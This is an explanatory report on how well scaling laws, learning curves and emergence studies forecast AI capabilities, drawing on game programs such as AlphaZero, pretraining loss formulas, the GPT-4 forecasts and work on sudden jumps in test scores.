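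This curve has a true ceiling, since no amount of compute can improve on perfect play. The curve rose in a nearly straight line until the programs got close to perfect play, so it gave little sign of the ceiling before then. Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a program had discovered some key insight, and found none. The absence of jumps may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

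A curve fitted only to small boards accurately predicted performance on larger ones, and the error shrank exponentially as Jones added more board sizes to the fit. Adding one to the board's side length multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needs about 49 times as much as a 7×7. The accuracy of these forecasts is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping for warning, because a forecaster could see the whole learning curve for a larger board before anyone trained on it. But the method required a family of problems that differ only in size. Nobody knows how to make a small version of running a company that would allow similar forecasts about the real task.

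Programs can also spend compute while playing, by searching further ahead before each move. Jones found that with ten times as much training, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice without searching, more than 2,000 points below the full program.

Testers can use this exchange to get earlier warning. If they run today's model with fifteen times the usual search, they can preview what tenfold more training would produce with the usual search. The preview is limited because the benefit of extra search also follows an S-curve and eventually stops growing. According to Fogelson and colleagues, language models have so far shown sharply diminishing returns from more compute per task on METR's time-horizon tests.

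### Where the slope changes and where scaling fails

The amount of training needed to gain a rating point differs from game to game. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and must rotate a quarter of the board at the end of each turn. They repeated every training run six times from different random starting points and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players.

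Strength again followed a power law until the programs approached perfect play. The exponent for compute was 0.55 in both games. Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3, and Neumann and Gros could not say whether the games or the network design caused the difference. With an exponent of 0.55, a tenfold increase in compute adds 220 Elo points, so gaining 1,000 points takes about 35,000 times as much compute. In Hex, a tenfold increase adds 500 points, so the same gain takes 100 times as much.

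The exponents for the number of parameters were 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, provided that training went on long enough. Together, the two power laws imply that the best network size for a given compute budget grows as compute to the power of about 0.62. Neumann and Gros also found that the network's error on positions with known answers was a poor predictor of how playing strength would scale, even though training works by reducing this kind of error.

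In a follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) looked for the origin of these power laws. Zipf's law is a pattern best known from language, in which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Board positions in AlphaZero's games follow a similar pattern, and so do positions in games of random moves, so the pattern comes mainly from the way games branch. Every game passes through the opening position, fewer pass through any particular second position, and very few share a position twenty moves later. The programs' errors were lowest on the most frequent positions. This fits a theory that language models learn tasks in order of frequency, so that each increase in size adds rarer tasks and the average error falls as a power law.

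The same study found two games in which the power law did not hold. In Checkers and Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, larger networks played better up to a certain size and then got worse. Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play does not explain the decline. Both games remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, and those positions become unusually common in the training data. The largest Oware networks got better at such endings but lost some of what they had learned about openings, which matter far more for winning.

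This explanation is incomplete, because removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem. The reversal is still a useful warning to forecasters. The straight part of the Oware curve looks like the curves for Connect Four and Pentago, and nothing in the smaller programs' ratings indicated that larger ones would do worse. The anomaly was visible in how often positions occurred, but someone looking only at the scaling curve would not have checked that.

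### Hours in one run, decades in history

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. By 1957 there was a program with a rating of around 800, typical of a human beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any human has achieved. Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov does not count as reaching superhuman level, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The 1957 figure is shaky because it comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

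Grace (2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, from some time before 1987 to 2017. For the computer game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) estimates about 21 years. In image classification, AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

Before these figures existed, some people expected AI to cross the human range very quickly. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes the argument that the difference in intelligence between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a person, so a machine that improves steadily past the level of a mouse should pass ordinary people and Einstein at almost the same time. The writer had found this convincing, but concedes that Grace's evidence from chess and Go points the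 other way.

In 33 hours of self-play, AlphaGo Zero went from playing like a beginner to surpassing AlphaGo Lee, which was rated about as high as the best human player. That is roughly 8,000 times as fast as the historical trend in Go. AlphaZero passed through the whole range of human skill at chess in less than four hours.

These results are consistent because the figures in hours come from training curves, while those in decades come from historical trends. A training curve starts after people have invented the method, written the code and built the chips. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of some of that earlier work when they compared the network designs of AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. The 36-hour climb does not include the time researchers took to find these two improvements.

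The curve for a single training run also has a different shape from the curve over years. Suppose that rating rises by 500 points per tenfold increase in compute. A training run on fixed hardware adds compute at a constant rate, so it gains 500 points between its first hour and its tenth, and another 500 by its hundredth. Its curve flattens throughout, even though the rating is nowhere near a ceiling. Over the years, the compute available to chess programs has grown roughly exponentially, so the rating should rise in a straight line.

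Chess programs improved at a roughly steady pace, and reaching human level hardly changed it. The best program's rating rose from 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year, and then to 3,558 in 2020, an average of 47 points a year. At 43 points a year, a program's strength doubles every 2.8 years. Climbing from 2,200, where professional play begins, to the best human rating ever recorded takes about 16 years at that pace, so people had plenty of warning of superhuman chess.

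There was less warning in Go than the average rate of progress over 30 years suggests. Go programs improved gradually for decades, until AlphaGo. AlphaGo's first published version, rated 3,144, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Its successor, rated 3,739, beat Lee Sedol five months later. AlphaGo therefore crossed the last part of the human range, from a strong professional to one of the best players in the world, in months.

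The historical record is the better guide to how soon a future ability will arrive if it requires ideas that nobody has had yet, but training time is the better guide if the method already exists and somebody only needs to run it. The AlphaZero results on chess and shogi came out in December 2017, seven weeks after the paper on AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. Chess programs were already superhuman by then, so the results surprised people without endangering anyone. A method that transferred as easily to a field where machines were still weak would give much less notice than the field's history suggests.

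### What general AI lacks

Games have several features that make this kind of speed possible, and most useful work lacks at least one of them.

AlphaZero had the exact rules of the game, so its search could simulate any sequence of moves without error. A program for chemistry or business negotiation has no such simulator, and one that learns from an inaccurate simulator will learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

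Practice games were also very quick to play. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play the 44 million games in AlphaZero's chess run. If each attempt took an hour, 44 million attempts would take one system about 5,000 years. Thousands of copies working in parallel could shorten the wait, but they would not reduce the total hours of practice, and they could not speed up a single month-long experiment on living cells. This objection is strongest for physical work and weakest for short tasks on a computer.

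Every game ended with an unambiguous result. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests come close to that. Legal advice and research strategy do not, because someone has to judge the result, and that person may be slow, expensive or wrong.

Finally, the vertical axis is harder to interpret outside games. An Elo rating measures a player's strength only relative to the pool of players, so adding 1,000 points to everyone would leave every prediction unchanged. The Elo system also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, which fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. Jones could anchor the scale to perfect play, but general ability has no known equivalent, so a forecaster cannot tell how much improvement is still possible.

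Language models, however, may need far less practice than a program that starts from random play, because pretraining has already given them a great deal of human knowledge. An experiment with AlphaGo Zero is a partial test of this. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games by human experts. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program surpassed it within 24 hours of training. Human examples were therefore not needed to reach the higher level of play in a field with exact rules and a clear reward.

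### Learning curves for language models

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is the closest thing to self-play in today's language models. The model attempts problems with checkable answers instead of playing an opponent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time on measuring how performance grows in such training. They tracked the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed on problems outside the training set, and found that it followed an S-curve in the logarithm of compute:

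R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. The second term contains the expression 1/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B). If strength is a power law in compute with exponent B, this is the expected score of a player with compute C against a fixed opponent with compute Cmid. A win rate against a fixed opponent must level off even while strength keeps growing, and a pass rate on fixed problems can level off in the same way.

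That cannot be the whole explanation, because even the best training recipe that Khatri and colleagues found had a ceiling of only 61 per cent. Ceilings also depended on details unrelated to the difficulty of the problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. A larger model beat a smaller one's final performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Letting models write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final level, so a recipe that was ahead at first could finish behind. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence that the next recipe will plateau at the same level.

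Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run with a single stable recipe and correctly forecast its course to 100,000 hours. They left out the earliest part of training, where the fits were less stable. Some other recipes broke down in longer runs.

However, a doubling is a short forecast, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the curve's shape can be ambiguous even over that range. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, once on mathematics and once on mathematics with some coding problems, and fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fits were excellent and often nearly indistinguishable. When they extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the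 S-curve had predicted.

Their theory explains why the early data could not show which formula was right. In a simplified model of training, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range, with errors below 1 per cent while the probability of choosing a valid strategy rises by up to 30 percentage points. Forecasts were also less reliable outside mathematics, as scores on coding and planning tests strayed further from the fitted curves. Scores on individual tests were more erratic than their average, so it is harder to warn of a particular ability than to forecast the average score.

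It is also unclear how much of this progress is new ability, whereas a game program that started from nothing gained all of its ability in training. Cheng and colleagues compared the methods a model used before and after reinforcement learning on 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of distinct approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in sixteen attempts by the original model. These approaches may have been new, or they may have been too rare to appear in so few attempts, in which case sampling the original model many more times could reveal the ability before training. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the original model succeeded in 3.8 per cent of single attempts but solved 34 per cent of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training raised these figures to 9.9 and 51 per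 cent.

None of these curves is exponential or hyperbolic in compute, but they can still rise quickly in calendar time. When B is about 2, as in some of Khatri and colleagues' runs, multiplying compute by nine raises the pass rate from 10% to 90% of its total gain. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, its early reasoning models. An increase that large can cover most of such an S-curve between one model and the next.

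## Do scaling laws let developers foresee what a larger model will do?

Developers can accurately forecast a larger model's pretraining loss from much smaller models. They can also forecast some test scores, though less dependably. They have no method for listing the abilities a model will have at a given loss, so a company planning a large training run has to wait to learn most of what it wants to know about the model.

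### The formula

The usual scaling law gives the loss L of a language model from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

The other five letters are constants, which researchers estimate by training many models and fitting the formula to their losses. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from a limited amount of training. As N and D grow, these two terms shrink as power laws but never reach zero.

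Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 models. They found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, although a later refit of their data gave somewhat different values. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so anyone can work out what loss a given amount of compute should achieve. The table shows the results for DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla, which used about the same amount of training compute, and for a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute.

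| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |

More than four fifths of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The formula had correctly predicted which model would be better, but it did not predict the exam score.

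The last row shows how little the loss alone tells us about what a model can do. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 means the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token (the geometric average) rises from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent. An engineer can calculate that rise years before anyone trains the model, but can't tell from it whether the model will be able to pass a bar exam.

### A short history

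Scaling laws are older than large language models. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces them to 1994, when Cortes and colleagues described a neural network's error as a power law in the amount of training data, plus a constant. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues showed that the same formula holds over many orders of magnitude. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* made the subject famous in 2020 and extended it to compute. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) lists the 2020 exponents as 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The 2020 formulas had no constant term E, so they implied that loss would fall to zero with unlimited parameters and data.

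They also led to bad advice. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. The results differed partly because the 2020 study used the same training schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, and partly because many of its models were very small. By 2022 several companies had followed the earlier advice and trained very large models on only about 300 billion tokens.

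The loss followed a power law in the measured range, but the projections for larger models were still wrong. The 2022 study has a milder version of the same problem. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in the relation between compute and the best achievable loss, so fits to their smallest, middle and largest runs gave different projections.

Researchers can also miss a scaling law that exists if they try too few training settings on their small models. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not fit a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was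 accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a forecaster who tries too few combinations may wrongly conclude that progress is erratic.

### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

The best-known advance forecasts concern GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one forecast of its loss and one of its coding ability.

To forecast GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their losses on its own code, which was not in the training data, and fitted a power law with a floor. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

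The coding forecast used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and models trained with up to one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI had each model attempt each problem many times and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate. The logarithm makes very weak abilities measurable. Improving from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 would hardly change an ordinary test score, but on a logarithmic scale it counts as much as improving from one in ten to certain success. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. The forecasts were accurate except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

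These forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems. The method requires every small model to solve each problem at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. OpenAI could therefore predict how much better GPT-4 would be only on problems that small models occasionally solved. People most need a warning about the problems that small models never solved.

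OpenAI's report also gives an example of a task that was hard to predict. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a gamble was worth taking given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite answer. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would therefore have wrongly predicted a further decline. The report also doesn't describe any advance forecast of exam results, although GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom tenth.

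In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead this kind of forecast can reach. They used 128 grade-school mathematics problems and Pythia, a public family of models in eight sizes, with copies saved at many points in training. They set aside the result of the model trained with the most compute and predicted it from models trained with less. The forecasts became reliable only when those models included some trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. That threshold rose to about a thirtieth when they counted a problem as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded.

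That is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's factor of a thousand. OpenAI designed its whole training system to behave predictably at different sizes, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different tests. Even a factor of a hundred is useful to a developer, because the test model costs only 1 per cent as much as the full run.

### From loss to test scores

Many forecasters predict a larger model's test score in two steps. They extrapolate the loss to that model's compute, then use existing models to estimate what score goes with that loss. The second step is reasonable because models of different sizes that reach the same loss often get similar scores.

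Scaling laws can work well for forecasting what a larger model will do. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes forecasting a model's combined score on a collection of language tasks. For each of 17 tasks, the researchers fitted a power law from compute to the model's loss on the correct answers, and then a curve from that loss to accuracy. They averaged the 17 predictions and scaled the result up to the full collection. For a model left out of every fit, the method predicted a score of 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865.

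The least reliable step is converting loss into a test score. Suppose the score follows an S-curve in the loss, and is 50 per cent at a loss of 1.86 and 73 per cent at 1.84. If developers forecast a loss of 1.86 and the actual loss is 1.84, an error of about 1 per cent in the loss makes the forecast score 23 points too low. If all the small models score zero, developers have no curve to fit. Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. A model may raise its probability for the right answer from 20 to 30 per cent and still get the question wrong, because its probability for one of the wrong answers has risen to 40 per cent.

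In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores change regularly with loss. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, as the loss improved, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

They also found that seemingly minor choices changed the result. One is the text on which researchers measure the loss. When it was web text, models trained on a collection called RedPajama looked better on a test of questions about conversations than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages. When it was computer code, the C4 models looked better. Another test, CommonsenseQA, gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in a second study that used a different number of answer choices.

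The 39 per cent figure does not measure the share of all abilities that are predictable. One test, BoolQ, seemed to have no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a trend appeared in the study with a wider range. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe their result as a finding about current practice, which better methods might improve.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues showing that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under tightly controlled conditions. The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on a related result, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their designs differ and even if nobody could have named those capabilities in advance.

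A developer can meet these conditions within one series of test models, but they don't hold when people compare different companies' models or when a developer changes its data from one year to the next. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text and compared that ranking with their results on six hard tests. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The paper then measured how well each model predicted the words of expert solutions to test problems. A combination of such measures, chosen using other tests, raised the correlation to 0.81.

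A forecast of the pretraining loss also leaves out whatever reinforcement learning will add later.

### Forecasts from public models

Outsiders usually can't afford to train a series of models, but they can test the ones that companies release. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. The scores were so closely correlated that three underlying factors accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation, and one factor for nearly 80 per cent. Within a family, the main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

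Ruan and colleagues used the factors to predict scores on harder tests, including some that other researchers had called unpredictable, such as unscrambling words. They fitted S-curves to the scores of weaker models and could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply, even when those models performed only slightly better than chance. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models in September. The predictions held up, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than the models in the original fit. The team also used weaker models' scores to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents.

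This is good evidence that abilities improve regularly, but weaker evidence that people can get advance warning. Ruan and colleagues needed GPT-4's scores on standard benchmarks to predict its agent scores, so GPT-4 already had to exist. A forecast made before training would also have to predict the standard scores from compute, and the relation between compute and those scores differs between model families. When Ruan and colleagues used training compute directly, their predictions were much worse.

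### When small models score zero

The best recent results come from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a way to get information from models that fail a test completely. The method makes the test gradually easier by giving the model hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Scores rise smoothly as the hints get stronger, even for models that score almost nothing without help.

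Giving a model more help with a problem has much the same effect as training it with more compute. On a test of grade-school mathematics, models in one series scored close to zero until training compute reached 10^22 operations. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7 per cent. The hint raised scores about as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit one S-curve to compute and hint strength together, then use it to predict how a large model will perform without a hint.

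They tested this on a model trained with 10^23 operations, which scored 25.9 per cent. Their fit to models with at most a thousandth of that compute predicted the score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law was off by 13 points, and by 12 even when the fit included models with a tenth of the target's compute. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

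This partly solves the problem that made OpenAI leave out the hardest coding problems. The most accurate version of the method mixes the small model's predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model, but the teacher can be a modest model that has been given the answer. The method's main limitation is that somebody must already have a good solution to reveal. Worked solutions exist for known software vulnerabilities and past mathematics competitions, but not for unsolved research problems. The method also can't help predict abilities that nobody has thought to test.

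### Bends beyond the data

All these forecasts assume that the pattern in the small models continues. Caballero and colleagues studied what happens when it does not. Their formula joins several power laws, so that on a log-log graph the curve consists of nearly straight pieces with bends between them. With one bend and no floor, the error y at scale x is

y = k × x^(−p) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−q × f).

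Here k sets the overall level and p is the steepness before the bend. The curve bends at scale d, after which its steepness is p + q. A smaller f makes the bend sharper.

If q = 1 and the bend is sharp (f = 0.1), the error at half the bend's scale is only 0.01 per cent below the old trend, far too little to notice when training runs differ by chance. At twice the bend's scale, the error is half what the old trend would give. A gentle bend (f = 1) is much easier to anticipate, because the error is already 9 per cent below the old trend at a tenth of the bend's scale.

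When Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, they found a sharp bend at about 415 training examples, where the error began to fall much faster. To predict the rest of the curve, they needed results from runs with up to 720 examples. They then simulated the curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. They still needed data from up to 415 examples, practically at the bend, so more measurements at smaller scales would not have helped.

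The formula is useful once the data extend close to a bend. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler formulas, and it gave the best extrapolations on 69 per cent of image tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks. But nearly all of these comparisons used data from around a bend. If another sharp bend lies well beyond the largest model in the fit, Caballero and colleagues know of no way to predict the curve after it.

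A straight line fitted to results from many small models is reasonable evidence about the next, slightly larger model, but much weaker evidence about one a thousand times larger. Pretraining loss is safer to extrapolate than scores on particular tasks, because it usually follows a power law. Task scores depart from a straight line more often, but they are what people need to know about.

### Who gets the warning

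Developers can forecast a large model's loss before they start training it. Because training takes months, this gives them months of warning, but only about the loss and not about what the model will be able to do. Yudkowsky remarked in November 2026, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That is a fair description of the field. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 is close to a counterexample, but it covered only one test and was based on compute rather than loss. Even a perfect method for predicting ability from loss would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed over that period.

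Developers can get more warning of a danger if they can describe it in advance. A company worried about attacks on software can write a test with solutions and try it on a series of small models before training a large one. It may then learn roughly how much compute the ability requires. The forecast could still fail if the curve bends or if later training improves the ability more than expected.

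Outsiders usually have neither the loss forecast nor the results of such tests. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data from the GPT-4 report, and the report's graphs showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so nobody outside OpenAI could have reproduced the forecast even after the model came out. OpenAI published a loss history in November 2026, but it described models that already existed. Caballero and colleagues point out that organisations with more compute can collect more data points and so make better forecasts, which leaves universities with less foresight than large companies.

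In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before starting large training runs, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If developers published such forecasts when they registered them, outsiders could have warning of the listed abilities before the run instead of only at the model's release.

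## Why can an ability appear suddenly when the loss falls smoothly?

A model's loss can fall steadily while its score on some task stays at zero and then shoots up. Sometimes the scoring rule causes the jump, because the model was improving all along but the test gave no credit for partial success. In other cases something inside the model does change quickly, but the change barely shows in the loss, which averages over a great many skills. Either way, people get warning only if someone is already tracking a quantity that changes before the score does, which researchers call a progress measure.

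### Flat, then steep

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a scaling curve, the score stays close to random guessing up to some amount of compute and then rises well above chance. The paper collects cases from five families of language models. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples before the question.

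| Task | First model above chance | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
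| Telling which sense of a word a sentence uses (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

People can easily misread the flat part of such a curve, as they did with the Word in Context test. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, which had the same basic design, did no better at 62 billion parameters but scored well above chance at 540 billion.

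Some techniques also work only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only once training reached about 10^23 operations. A developer who tried this fine-tuning on a small model would have had good reason to drop it.

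### Thirty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 30 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^30. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the success rate from about 4 per cent to 74 per cent.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 0.1% |
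| 90% | 27 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 97.5% | 29.3 | 47% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

The middle column rises gently while the right-hand column rises steeply. A small test makes that steep rise look even more sudden. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model that gets 80 per cent of steps right has an 88 per cent chance of completing none, so it would usually score the same as a model with no skill.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps arise in this way. In its simple model, the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, so the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly towards 1. If a test requires L correct tokens in a row, the chance of passing is that probability to the power L, so the curve looks more abrupt when the answer is longer.

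"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method can make gradual improvement look sudden. It used the GPT-3 family and two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The spacing of the models also contributed to the jump. Only four sizes were available for testing, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual rise over that 26-fold gap would look like a leap.

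Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many reported jumps. More than 92 per cent of those jumps appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Some jumps may also be due to chance, since about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families give up to 88,000 combinations in which to find one.

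"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes jumps that researchers created on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

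Wei and colleagues had seen part of this a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would rise sharply. They also thought the lack of partial credit was at most part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick a category.

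### When only the whole answer counts

Many people who use a model care only about complete success. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that Jason Wei and others defended the earlier findings by arguing that the right answer is what matters in arithmetic. If someone paying a bill asks for 100 plus 278, 376 is closer than −9.34, but both are useless. Attackers also need complete success, since a break-in that needs 30 correct steps fails if the model gets only 29 right. The danger therefore rises with the right-hand column of the table rather than the middle one.

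This reply is consistent with the finding about scoring rules. The jump in useful performance is real, and anyone who had counted correct steps could have foreseen it, provided they also knew how many steps the real task has and whether a mistake on one of them is fatal. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake is fatal, it completes a 30-step task 74 per cent of the time but a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. The computer scientist Tianshi Li made the related objection in Quanta Magazine that the 2023 study does not explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

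Changing the scoring rule does not remove every jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not say it would. The best evidence is in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, for which Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exam questions, and one set of mathematics problems in both English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

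For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two measures that give partial credit. The probability that the model gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same loss and then rose. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but this didn't require any knowledge of the answers. Lower scores are better, and with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. Such improvement may explain some of the smooth curves in the 2023 study, which also used the Brier score for multiple-choice questions.

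A threshold in the loss implies a threshold in size. If the loss of a model with N parameters is E + (N0/N)^a, where E is the loss of a perfect predictor and N0 and a are constants, then it reaches a threshold loss of T when

N = N0 × (T − E)^(−1/a).

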